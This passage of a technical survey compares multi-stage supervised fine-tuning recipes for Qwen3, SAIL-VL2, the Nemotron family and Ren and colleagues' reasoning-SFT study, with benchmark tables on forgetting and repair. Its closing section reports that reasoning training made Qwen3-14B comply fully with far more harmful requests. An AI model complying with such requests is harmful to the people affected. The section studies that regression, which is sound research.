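| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

The IFEval scores are close to DeepSeek's, which were 72.0, 78.1 and 83.3 at the same three points in the pipeline. In both cases, about half of the gain came from the SFT stage with general data and the rest from RL.

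When Alibaba chose problems for the first SFT, it removed requests for general text and anything it could not easily verify. The fusion stage drew its thinking data from the remaining problems, so its instruction-following examples were nearly all non-thinking. Thinking-mode IFEval still rose by 5.4 points, which looks like transfer from one mode to the other, as in Hugging Face's test on SmolLM3.

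Mathematics and programming scores, by contrast, fell slightly. AIME fell by 1.9 points in the fusion stage and 0.5 in the general RL stage, and LiveCodeBench fell by 1.2 and 1.5. The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks compromised the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and says it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. Any one of these drops is small enough to be chance. The conjecture is more believable because all four changes were drops, but the team shows no run that continued SFT on thinking data alone, which could have separated the effect of general data from the effect of further training.

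DeepSeek's model rose four points on AIME after the second SFT, while Alibaba's fell two. The evidence is too thin to credit the restart for this difference. Alibaba's model had less to gain, because it was already at 83.8, ten points above DeepSeek's, and it trained on its own answers to old problems. Neither company tried the other's method on its own model.

### SAIL-VL2 and the 10:90 mix

The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), from a ByteDance team and LV-NUS Lab, applies the same sequence to models that answer questions about images, each with a Qwen3 model as its language half. After several stages of general SFT, the team ran SFT on 400,000 reasoning traces, RL on problems with checkable answers, a second SFT called Think-Fusion, and a final round of RL. Like Alibaba, the team continued training from the RL-trained weights.

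Think-Fusion uses 900,000 direct-answer samples, meant to maintain general ability, and 100,000 reasoning samples, chosen from the model's best attempts during RL. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 1,024, or about 980 updates, at a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fiftieth of DeepSeek's starting rate. The difference makes sense because DeepSeek had to build a reasoning model from a pretrained one, while the SAIL-VL2 team only had to adjust a model that could already reason.

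The report doesn't show whether 10:90 is a good ratio, because it gives no scores from before or after this stage and no results for other ratios. The finished 8-billion-parameter thinking model averages 54.4 on six visual reasoning benchmarks, ahead of the other open models in the team's comparison. But the instruction-following scores cover only the versions without the reasoning stages, so the report doesn't show how those stages affected instruction following, which the 900,000 samples were meant to maintain.

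One measurement in the report, made before the reasoning stages, bears on restoring general skills. Merging two checkpoints from similar training runs raised the average over nine image benchmarks from about 75 to 76.6, but merging two that differed in settings and data mix lowered it from about 75 to 12.9. The kind of merge that repaired SmolLM3 may therefore fail badly when the two models differ greatly.

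### The three mixes in samples and in tokens

DeepSeek publishes enough data to calculate both shares for its second SFT. The token shares here are based on the number of samples multiplied by their average length.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
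| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

General data makes up more than a fifth of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens. Its 178,000 samples fall short of the 200,000 in DeepSeek's description, probably because the software-engineering samples are counted as code. DeepSeek doesn't state how it averaged the loss. Under the usual per-token average, general data supplied about 6% of the training signal, yet the model reached 78.1 on IFEval. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that the amount of data matters more than its proportion, since 178,000 samples is a lot. Some samples are also richer than ordinary chat because DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reasoning trace before the answer. DeepSeek says these traces help the model pick out format constraints, but gives no figures.

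Reasoning's share of the SAIL-VL2 mix is harder to determine. The team's token totals are 0.4 billion for the 400,000 traces of its first reasoning stage and 1 billion for the million samples of Think-Fusion, or about 1,000 tokens per sample in both. If the traces kept that length, reasoning would be 10% of the tokens as well as 10% of the samples. But those totals probably include questions and images, which the loss leaves out. If a trace is ten times as long as a direct answer, reasoning makes up 53% of the answer tokens. The share of answer tokens is the relevant one because the report's loss formula sums the token losses and divides by the number of samples, which gives every answer token equal weight.

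Alibaba doesn't report thinking data's share of samples or tokens in Qwen3's fusion stage. If the traces were as long as DeepSeek's, which average about 6,470 tokens, and direct answers averaged 444 tokens, as in Hugging Face's instruction-following set, thinking data would make up more than half of the tokens once it exceeded 6.4% of the samples. Its share of the samples was very likely higher than that. But token share overstates the influence of reasoning data in this recipe, because the model wrote the traces itself. The non-thinking answers were new to it and could change the weights much more than their token share suggests.

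## NVIDIA's Nemotron models: three stages, two stages, one stage

Between August 2025 and October 2026, NVIDIA published SFT recipes with one, two, three, four and at least six stages for its open Nemotron models. Unlike DeepSeek, NVIDIA keeps training the same weights from one stage to the next, and some stages mainly repair damage from an earlier one. For one model, NVIDIA also published text scores after every stage.

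### Nemotron Nano 2: a repair for tool calling

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model with three SFT stages. Stage 1 covers every subject and uses about 80 billion of the roughly 90 billion tokens in all of post-training. The data has about 11.5 million samples: 5 million multilingual, 2 million science, 1.5 million mathematics, 1.5 million conversations, 1.1 million code, and 400,000 tool-calling samples, in which the model calls an outside program and uses the result. For roughly 10% of the prompts, NVIDIA added answers with the reasoning trace removed, which taught the model to answer directly when the user turns reasoning off.

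In stage 1, NVIDIA joined the samples into sequences of about 128,000 tokens to waste less computation on padding and to preserve the long-context ability from pretraining. This stage improved most benchmark scores but made tool calling less accurate. NVIDIA thinks joining the samples disrupted the learning of tool-calling patterns, so in stage 2 it kept them separate and trained on the whole tool-calling set plus a representative subsample of the other data.

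The diagnosis is plausible but untested. Tool calling made up only about 3.5% of the stage 1 samples, and stage 2 both raised that share and stopped joining samples, so either change could have improved the accuracy. NVIDIA doesn't say how far the accuracy fell or how much of the loss stage 2 recovered. Its next small model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also counts against the diagnosis. NVIDIA joined that model's training samples, including tool-calling data, into sequences of 256,000 tokens and used no separate stage for tool calling.

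Stage 3 added long-context examples and examples whose reasoning trace is cut off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, followed by the original final answer. Users of Nano 2 can limit how long it reasons, and the software inserts the marker that ends the trace when the model reaches that limit. Before training on the cut-off examples, the model often compensated with a longer final answer, or kept reasoning and ended the trace a second time. The added examples eliminated both faults.

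### Merging a reasoning checkpoint with a chat checkpoint

After SFT, NVIDIA improved different skills in separate branches. For instruction following, it took 16,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, added constraints like those in IFEval, and ran RL with a program that scored how well each answer met them. The IFEval score rose significantly. Other scores fluctuated slightly, so NVIDIA had to choose its checkpoint carefully. In another branch, preference training improved tool calling, and RL with a model of human preferences improved chat.

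Because gains in chat and gains in reasoning worked against each other, NVIDIA merged an RL checkpoint that was strong at reasoning with one that was strong at chat:

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $w$ is any one weight of the model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.20 in one checkpoint and 0.26 in the other becomes 0.23. NVIDIA tried nine values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that values around 0.5 gave a good compromise. Hugging Face used a much smaller value, 0.1, to repair SmolLM3. NVIDIA's merge probably worked because both checkpoints came from the same SFT model, whereas the SAIL-VL2 team's failed merge combined checkpoints trained with different settings and data. NVIDIA published no scores for the two parents or the other blends, so we can't tell how much of each skill the merged model lost.

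The table gives the merged model's scores with reasoning on, beside Alibaba's models of similar size.

| Benchmark | Nemotron Nano 2, 12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.5 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, July to December 2024 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| IFEval, instruction-level strict | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
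| BFCL v3, tool calling | 67.0 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| RULER, inputs of 128,000 tokens | 83.4 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| ArenaHard, chat judged by another model | 74.0 | 78.4 | 87.7 |

The model leads on programming and long inputs, matches the others on instruction following and tool calling, and is well behind on chat, its weakest area after the merge.

NVIDIA used merging again when it compressed the model to nine billion parameters. There, RL for instruction following lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. NVIDIA recovered them by training the small model for about 0.4 billion tokens to match the large model's predictions on the stage 3 data. RL on human preferences then improved chat but lowered other scores, which NVIDIA recovered by merging the checkpoints from before and after that step in equal parts.

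### Nemotron Nano V2 VL: learning to see, forgetting how to program

The best measurements of damage and repair come from *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA taught the finished 12-billion-parameter Nano 2 to work with images and video. After a warm-up that left the language model's weights unchanged, NVIDIA ran four SFT stages on the whole system:

1. **Images, up to 16,384 tokens per sample.** This stage used 32.5 million samples, or 112.5 billion tokens. About 40 billion of those tokens were text examples from Nano 2's own first SFT stage.
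2. **Video and multi-page documents, up to 49,152 tokens.** The 55 billion tokens included a quarter of the stage 1 data. NVIDIA tried several proportions and judged 25% a good balance between training cost and accuracy.
3. **Code only, up to 49,152 tokens.** NVIDIA added this stage after it saw LiveCodeBench fall. It had one million code-reasoning samples, or 15 billion tokens.
4. **Long inputs, up to 311,296 tokens.** The 74,000 samples came from Nano 2's third stage and averaged 160,000 tokens each.

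| Benchmark, reasoning on | Nano 2 before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, July to December 2024 | 70.0 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 75.9 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 71.3 |
| MATH-500 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 84.2 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
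| RULER | 77.9 | 8.8 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 72.1 |

Stage 1 lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score by 19 points even though 36% of the stage's tokens were replay. Dong and colleagues had kept most of a model's mathematics score by replaying 0.6% of the samples, so the amount of replay can't be the only factor. The 69-point drop on RULER is easier to explain, because nothing in the stage was longer than 16,384 tokens and RULER tests much longer inputs.

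NVIDIA first tried to fix the code problem within stage 1 by adding more code-reasoning examples and, separately, by switching off a loss setting that keeps short or long samples from dominating. Neither change worked. The code-only stage then recovered nearly all of the lost code performance in 3.5 hours of training, compared with 45 hours for the first two stages on the same number of machines.

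One possible reason, which NVIDIA doesn't discuss, is the length limit. The samples in the code-only stage averaged 15,000 tokens, while the replayed text in stage 1 averaged about 6,000. A limit of 16,384 tokens would have excluded many of the longer code traces, and adding more code examples under the same limit would not have included them. Stage 2 had room for longer traces, but its replay came from the stage 1 data. NVIDIA could have tested this by adding the million code samples to stage 2 instead of using them in a separate stage. Without that test, we don't know whether the code skill needed a separate stage or only longer examples.

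We can also infer little from the recovery about whether the skill had survived in the weights. One million samples is nearly as many as the 1.1 million code samples in Nano 2's original SFT, so NVIDIA was close to teaching the skill from scratch.

Stage 3 contained no images, conversations or general instructions, yet it did almost no harm to the model's performance on them. The chart-reading score went from 90.0 to 90.2 and the video-understanding score from 65.8 to 65.4. The IFEval score fell by 0.8 points, or about four prompts. The GPQA score fell by 2.4 points, or about five questions, and recovered in the next stage. A short stage on a single subject can therefore be safe even without replay, at least when the learning rate stays moderate (2 × 10⁻⁵ here) and the stage is small compared with the earlier training.

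Instruction following never recovered, ending six points (about 32 prompts) below where it started. Nano 2 owed much of its IFEval score to RL. The vision pipeline replayed only SFT data and ended without any RL, and replaying one stage's examples does not protect a skill the model learned in another.

### Nemotron-Cascade: the same general data in both stages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025), from another NVIDIA team, describes a two-stage recipe for 8- and 14-billion-parameter models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. The team made one pass over each of the following mixes.

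| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
| General data, including knowledge questions | About 4 million samples | The same data again |
| Mathematics | 2.77 million | 1.88 million new, harder |
| Code | 1.42 million | 1.39 million new |
| Science | 289,000 | 345,000 new, each used twice |
| Tool calling | None | 310,000 |
| Software engineering | None | 250,000, each used three times |
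| Main teacher for reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version |

By these counts, general data makes up about 47% of the samples in stage 1 and 44% in stage 2, so the recipe doesn't move from general data to reasoning as Motif's does. Instead, the stages differ in the length and difficulty of the traces and in the teacher. For the second mathematics set, the team dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1 had solved in fewer than 2,000 tokens and collected longer solutions to the rest.

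Wang and colleagues argue that RL needs less replay than SFT because the model generates its own answers during RL, so old behaviour that still earns a reward keeps appearing in the training data. They published no scores from between the two SFT stages, so it is unclear what the repeated general data preserved.

NVIDIA tested whether adding direct answers to the mix harms reasoning. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same thinking data, and one also trained on direct answers to the general prompts. The two scored 71.6 and 72.8 on AIME 2025, and both scored 56.7 on LiveCodeBench v6. The model with the extra data did four points worse on software engineering. As with SmolLM3, the two kinds of answer could mostly be combined in a single mix.

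RL then damaged instruction following far more than any SFT stage had in NVIDIA's vision model. The team ran RL one subject at a time, starting with human preferences.

| | After SFT | After RL on human preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict, 8B | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict, 14B | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | 81.1 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
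| LiveCodeBench v6, 14B | 63.1 | 72.3 | 74.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts similar to IFEval's and to a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict constraints. A separate round of RL on checkable instructions more than made up the loss, but results were much worse when they ran that round first. Three months later, they did put the instruction round first for their next model, because a different kind of reward model no longer hurt instruction following. This reversal within one group is a reason to distrust any fixed rule about order, although the example comes from RL rather than supervised fine-tuning.

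### One stage: Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2

Nemotron 3 Nano came out in the same month as the first Cascade models and uses a single SFT run. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The run covers more than 18 million samples in 13,000 updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

This one mix covered most of what NVIDIA had taught Nano 2 in separate stages. NVIDIA removed the reasoning trace from a random 10% of samples and truncated it in another 3%. It also included long-context examples averaging 128,000 tokens and conversations that use tools. To decide how much of each dataset to include, NVIDIA estimated how much data the model needed to perform best on that task alone, so small datasets could repeat many times and large ones only a few. NVIDIA had protected Nano 2's tool calling by training it in a separate stage, whereas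 the new recipe can protect it by repeating its examples throughout the run.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also dropped the second stage. They trained on all their samples together, packed into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and found that the model did best after about 1.5 epochs. That took 33,000 updates, or at most about 550 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

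Their account of SFT doesn't explain why they dropped the second stage or include a two-stage run for comparison. Packing probably made separate stages unnecessary, since the stages in the first Cascade recipe had different length limits and a 256,000-token sequence has room for both, but this is a guess about their motive.

The results don't settle the question either. After SFT, the 14-billion-parameter Cascade model scored 81.1 on AIME 2025, while the Cascade 2 model scored about 92. But Cascade 2 starts from NVIDIA's own base model instead of Alibaba's. Its training data has more than 26 million samples and uses newer teachers such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. It could also write up to 131,000 tokens per answer in testing, twice as many as its predecessor. Any of these differences could explain the 11-point gap.

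Nemotron 3 Nano and Cascade 2 share a base model and both use one SFT stage, yet the finished models scored 68.3 and 87.2 on LiveCodeBench v6. Differences in data and RL alone produced this 19-point gap, which would hide an effect of a few points from the number of stages.

Cascade 2 still needed repairs, but they came during RL. RL on instructions and tool use had lowered its AIME 2025 score to 89.9. To recover it, Yang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer itself and a teacher then judges every token of it. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the training signal is

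$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the model in question gives the token. If the teacher gives it 0.6 and the student 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. For mathematics the teacher was the model's own checkpoint from the end of SFT. Within 30 updates the score was back at 92.0, while ordinary RL on mathematics reached 91.0 after 25.

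Distillation is a more selective repair than merging, which averages every weight of two checkpoints. Distillation can use one teacher for mathematics and another for chat, and it changes the student only where the student's answers differ from the teachers'. It takes more compute because the student has to generate new answers and train on them, whereas a merge needs no training.

### Two stages again for the larger models

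NVIDIA went back to two stages for its bigger models. The 120-billion-parameter Super got a second stage to fix its weakness on long inputs with short answers. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, this stage changed how the loss was averaged, doubled the maximum sequence length to 512,000 tokens, and added examples of up to that length. NVIDIA credits the new averaging with restoring the lost ability, but the longer examples could explain some or all of the improvement. The paper gives no scores from before and after the second stage.

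The same weakness might explain the trouble with Nano 2. A tool call is usually a short output after a long input, since the prompt has to describe every available tool, and a per-token average gives such examples little weight. Training on a higher share of them would help in either case. NVIDIA doesn't make this connection, and it doesn't say which average it used for Nano 2.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) follows the Super procedure for the largest model in the family. Stage 1 trains on 204,800 packed sequences of 294,912 tokens, about 60 billion tokens in total. Stage 2 trains on 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens, about 10 billion in total, and includes additional long-context data. With a batch size of 64, stage 1 takes 3,200 updates and stage 2 takes 300. The second stage is a short extension to longer inputs, much like the last stages of Nano 2 and its vision version.

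Instead of adding more SFT stages for specialised skills, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models for Ultra, each with its own pipeline, and distilled them into one model in two rounds. The software-engineering specialist, for example, started again from the base model with SFT on agent data and then went through two rounds of RL. For subjects without a specialist, NVIDIA used the general model from before distillation as its own teacher, which should stop it from losing abilities it already had.

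The newest pair of models also differs in the number of stages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two-stage SFT for the larger model, Super, which also learns to handle images and video during those stages. The smaller model, Lightning, handles only text and has one SFT stage. Models that handle several kinds of input tend to have the most stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for example, numbers its SFT stages up to six, with longer sequences in the last two.

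| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Inputs | SFT stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 2 | August 2025 | 12 billion | Text | 3 |
| Nano V2 VL | November 2025 | 12 billion | Text, images, video | 4, after a warm-up |
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | 8 or 14 billion | Text | 2 |
| 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Text | 1 |
| Cascade 2 | March 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Text | 1 |
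| 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | Text | 2 |
| 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | Text, images, video | 2 |
| 3.5 Lightning | October 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Text | 1 |

All three single-stage models derive from the same base model, the pretrained version of Nemotron 3 Nano, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They show that one stage can be enough for a text model of that size and design.

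With the 3.5 Super model, NVIDIA moved some of the staging and some of the repairs to before SFT. To add Indian languages, it continued pretraining for 100 billion tokens, of which 90 billion repeated the earlier mixture. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 points, and English scores in the tested categories did not fall. NVIDIA then extended the model to inputs of a million tokens and trained it on 65 billion tokens of software-engineering material, in sequences of at most 256,000 tokens. After identical SFT, the model trained on this material fixed 61.8% of real software bugs in one test set-up, compared with 48.4% for the model without it. But the shorter sequences had damaged the model's use of very long inputs, as they had in the vision model. Its RULER score at a million tokens had fallen to 33.5, and another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised it to 81.0.

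## Ren and colleagues, 2026: abilities that fall and then recover during reasoning training

NVIDIA and the other developers published scores from the end of a stage, but scores from the middle of one can be very different. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on a single stage of reasoning data and tested the model at eight points during it. Instruction following collapsed almost at once and then recovered, and in their main model it ended slightly above where it had started.

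The training set has 20,480 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated a long reasoning trace and a worked solution for each, and the team kept only solutions whose final answer a program could confirm. Each run made eight passes over the data in batches of 256, or 640 updates, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The main student was Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, and the team repeated the run on ten other base models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tests cover mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, chat, truthfulness and safety. The IFEval scores are instruction-level strict and cover only the final answer, not the reasoning trace.

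### The dip and the recovery

These scores for Qwen3-14B are averages over three runs that differ only in random seed.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v2 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average IFEval response, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
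| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

After 20 updates, a quarter of the way through the first pass, the model had lost nearly half of its IFEval score and more than half of its programming score. The learning rate was still warming up then. IFEval returned to its starting level some time between the second and fourth passes. Stopping after one pass would give a six-point loss on IFEval, while stopping after eight would give a four-point gain. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 2.6 points on IFEval, so the dip is real, but the final gain is less certain.

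At 20 updates, responses averaged 28,300 tokens (last column) against a limit of 32,768, so most of them probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. A response without a final answer fails IFEval whether or not the model could have followed the instruction. Much of the dip may therefore come from a new tendency not to finish responses. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this tendency directly in a seven-billion-parameter model, which finished 24% of its responses after one pass over long traces and up to 89% after 32 passes.

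Ren and colleagues propose response length as a warning sign, since it rises sharply in the bad phase and falls as scores recover. They also counted phrases that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" and "hold on". In programming answers, these appeared about 17 to 19 times per 1,000 tokens at 40 updates and 8 to 10 times at the end. In one geometry problem, the model at 40 updates derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck and reached its length limit. The finished model made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, but found it by solving the problem a second way and comparing results. Li and colleagues saw student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces waste space in a similar way.

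Response length tracks the score only approximately. On LiveCodeBench the score was lowest at 20 updates, but responses were longest at 40, when the score was already back at its starting level. On reasoning tests, responses also stay longer than the base model's. GPQA responses grew from 1,000 tokens to 23,300 and then settled at 9,000, so a developer has to look for a peak and a decline rather than a fixed length.

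Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory, use a simpler rule in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 traces of at most 8,192 tokens, and consider the model sufficiently adapted once fewer than 5% of its validation responses are cut off. They found that this usually takes about four epochs.

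### Repeated exposure against new data

Eight passes involve more updates and more repetition than one pass. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on three schedules of 640 updates each.

| Examples | Batch size | Passes | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 163,840 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| About 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 20,480 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
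| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 20,480 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

The second and third schedules process the same number of examples. Training eight times on 2,500 examples scored 13 points higher on GPQA and 14 points higher on AIME than training once on 20,480. Its 3.6-point lead on IFEval is closer to the variation between seeds. The first schedule did best on all three tests, so variety still helps, although it also processed eight times as many examples as either of the others. It was the only one to finish above the base model's 64.2 on IFEval.

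Kopiczko and colleagues found the same advantage independently. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on AIME and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600, with 51,200 updates of one example each in both cases. They had chosen the learning rate to suit the single pass, which makes the result more convincing. The gains stopped once the model had memorised its training set, so that its top guess for nearly every next token was right. Past that point a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, got worse, averaging 29% after eight passes and 12% after 128. The researchers saw no more forgetting from repetition than from a single pass.

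Both experiments used at most about 50,000 examples. The first stage of Nemotron-Cascade made a single pass over more than eight million examples, and these results give no evidence that additional passes would have been better.

Too much training also did harm, but only with an aggressive learning-rate schedule. Ren and colleagues doubled the run to 16 passes over the data. When the learning rate decayed as before, AIME rose slightly to 68.7 and IFEval finished at 65.6. With a constant rate, IFEval finished at 60.9. With a constant rate twice as high, AIME fell from a peak of 56.7 to 37.0, LiveCodeBench finished below the base model at 30.9, and IFEval finished at 49.5. Programming responses, which had settled at about 14,000 tokens, grew to 23,300, so response length was a warning sign late in training as well as early.

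A low learning rate, the usual protection against forgetting, did not help in short runs because training ended before the model's IFEval score recovered. After one pass at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the score was 54.3. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, it was 40.5 after one pass and 41.6 in a two-pass run.

### What the examples contain

In the next experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the schedule and changed the data. One set used the same problems and worked solutions with the reasoning traces deleted. Another paired the same problems with solutions that people had written for a public collection, many of them short and some missing steps. A third contained only Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). They also built a programming set with long traces by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Each set has about 20,000 examples.

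| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v2 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, traces deleted | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, low-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
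| Programming with traces | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Deleting the traces removed nearly all of the gain on competition mathematics but gave a slightly higher IFEval score. The IFEval collapse also disappeared, with no checkpoint scoring more than three points below the starting level. The traces therefore seem responsible for both the collapse and most of the reasoning gain.

None of these data sets contains ordinary instruction examples, so the higher IFEval scores probably come from the base model learning to answer and stop. The scores are still far below the 91.3 that Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B assistant scored on the same measure in NVIDIA's comparison.

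The low-quality solutions lowered IFEval by 11 points and nearly halved the programming score. Ren and colleagues attribute this to quality, but the good solutions also came from a model related to the student, so their style may have been more familiar. Results from InternLM2.5-20B, which comes from a different developer, make that less likely. It finished at 52.6 on IFEval with the solutions from Qwen3-32B and 39.1 with the human ones. Wrong final answers may matter less than missing steps. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B only on long traces that ended in a wrong answer, it did about as well as when trained on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems.

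Most surprisingly, training on Countdown puzzles, which need only arithmetic, raised Qwen3-14B's score by 27 points on AIME and 11 on GPQA. The puzzles also gave higher scores than real mathematics problems without traces on every reasoning test here. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a failed attempt. The knowledge needed for the tests must already have been in the base model, and the training taught it to use that knowledge at length. InternLM2.5-20B, which starts with much weaker mathematics, barely improved on AIME (1.7 to 2.3) or MATH-500 (53.7 to 54.5). Instruction following fell on both models, by 3 points on Qwen3-14B and 11.5 on InternLM.

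### Models that did not recover

The table shows eight of the eleven base models, all trained for 640 updates on mathematics with traces.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval at its lowest | IFEval after | AIME 2024, before and after | GPQA Diamond, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 | 14.7, 66.0 | 41.8, 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 42.1 | 56.6 | 12.0, 47.7 | 37.5, 48.5 |
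| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 33.0 | 47.7 | 11.0, 30.7 | 14.6, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0 | 29.5 | 33.7 | 5.7, 5.0 | 14.3, 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.0 | 29.4 | 52.9 | 8.0, 51.0 | 28.6, 55.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 51.1 | 33.9 | 46.9 | 1.7, 16.7 | 20.9, 41.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.2 | 26.5 | 42.3 | 36.3, 54.7 | 31.6, 50.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 28.1 | 38.5 | 0.7, 39.3 | 8.2, 50.3 |

Larger models generally gained more on reasoning. Five of the eleven models, including Qwen3-14B, fully recovered their instruction following and finished above their starting IFEval score. The other six finished below it, including InternLM2.5-20B, which ended four points down although its GPQA score had doubled. Granite, which Ren and colleagues cite as a clear case of dip and recovery, finished above its starting reasoning scores but 13 points down on IFEval. The teacher may matter too, since InternLM ended level with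 its starting IFEval score when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little anywhere. Its AIME responses still averaged 29,900 tokens at the end, close to the limit. On one number-theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them and never reached a conclusion. Training on the data without traces worked better for this model, raising its IFEval score from 35.0 to 40.6.

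To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the trained 1.7B and 14B models gave to about 122,000 tokens of training text, taken from only 11 long responses. The 14B model gave the higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its advantage was largest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a decision about where the reasoning goes next.

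### The safety cost

Training on mathematics also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used a public set of 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training, 53.7% after training with traces and 23.3% after training on the same problems without traces. The training data contained nothing harmful, so the change seems to come from learning to reason at length.

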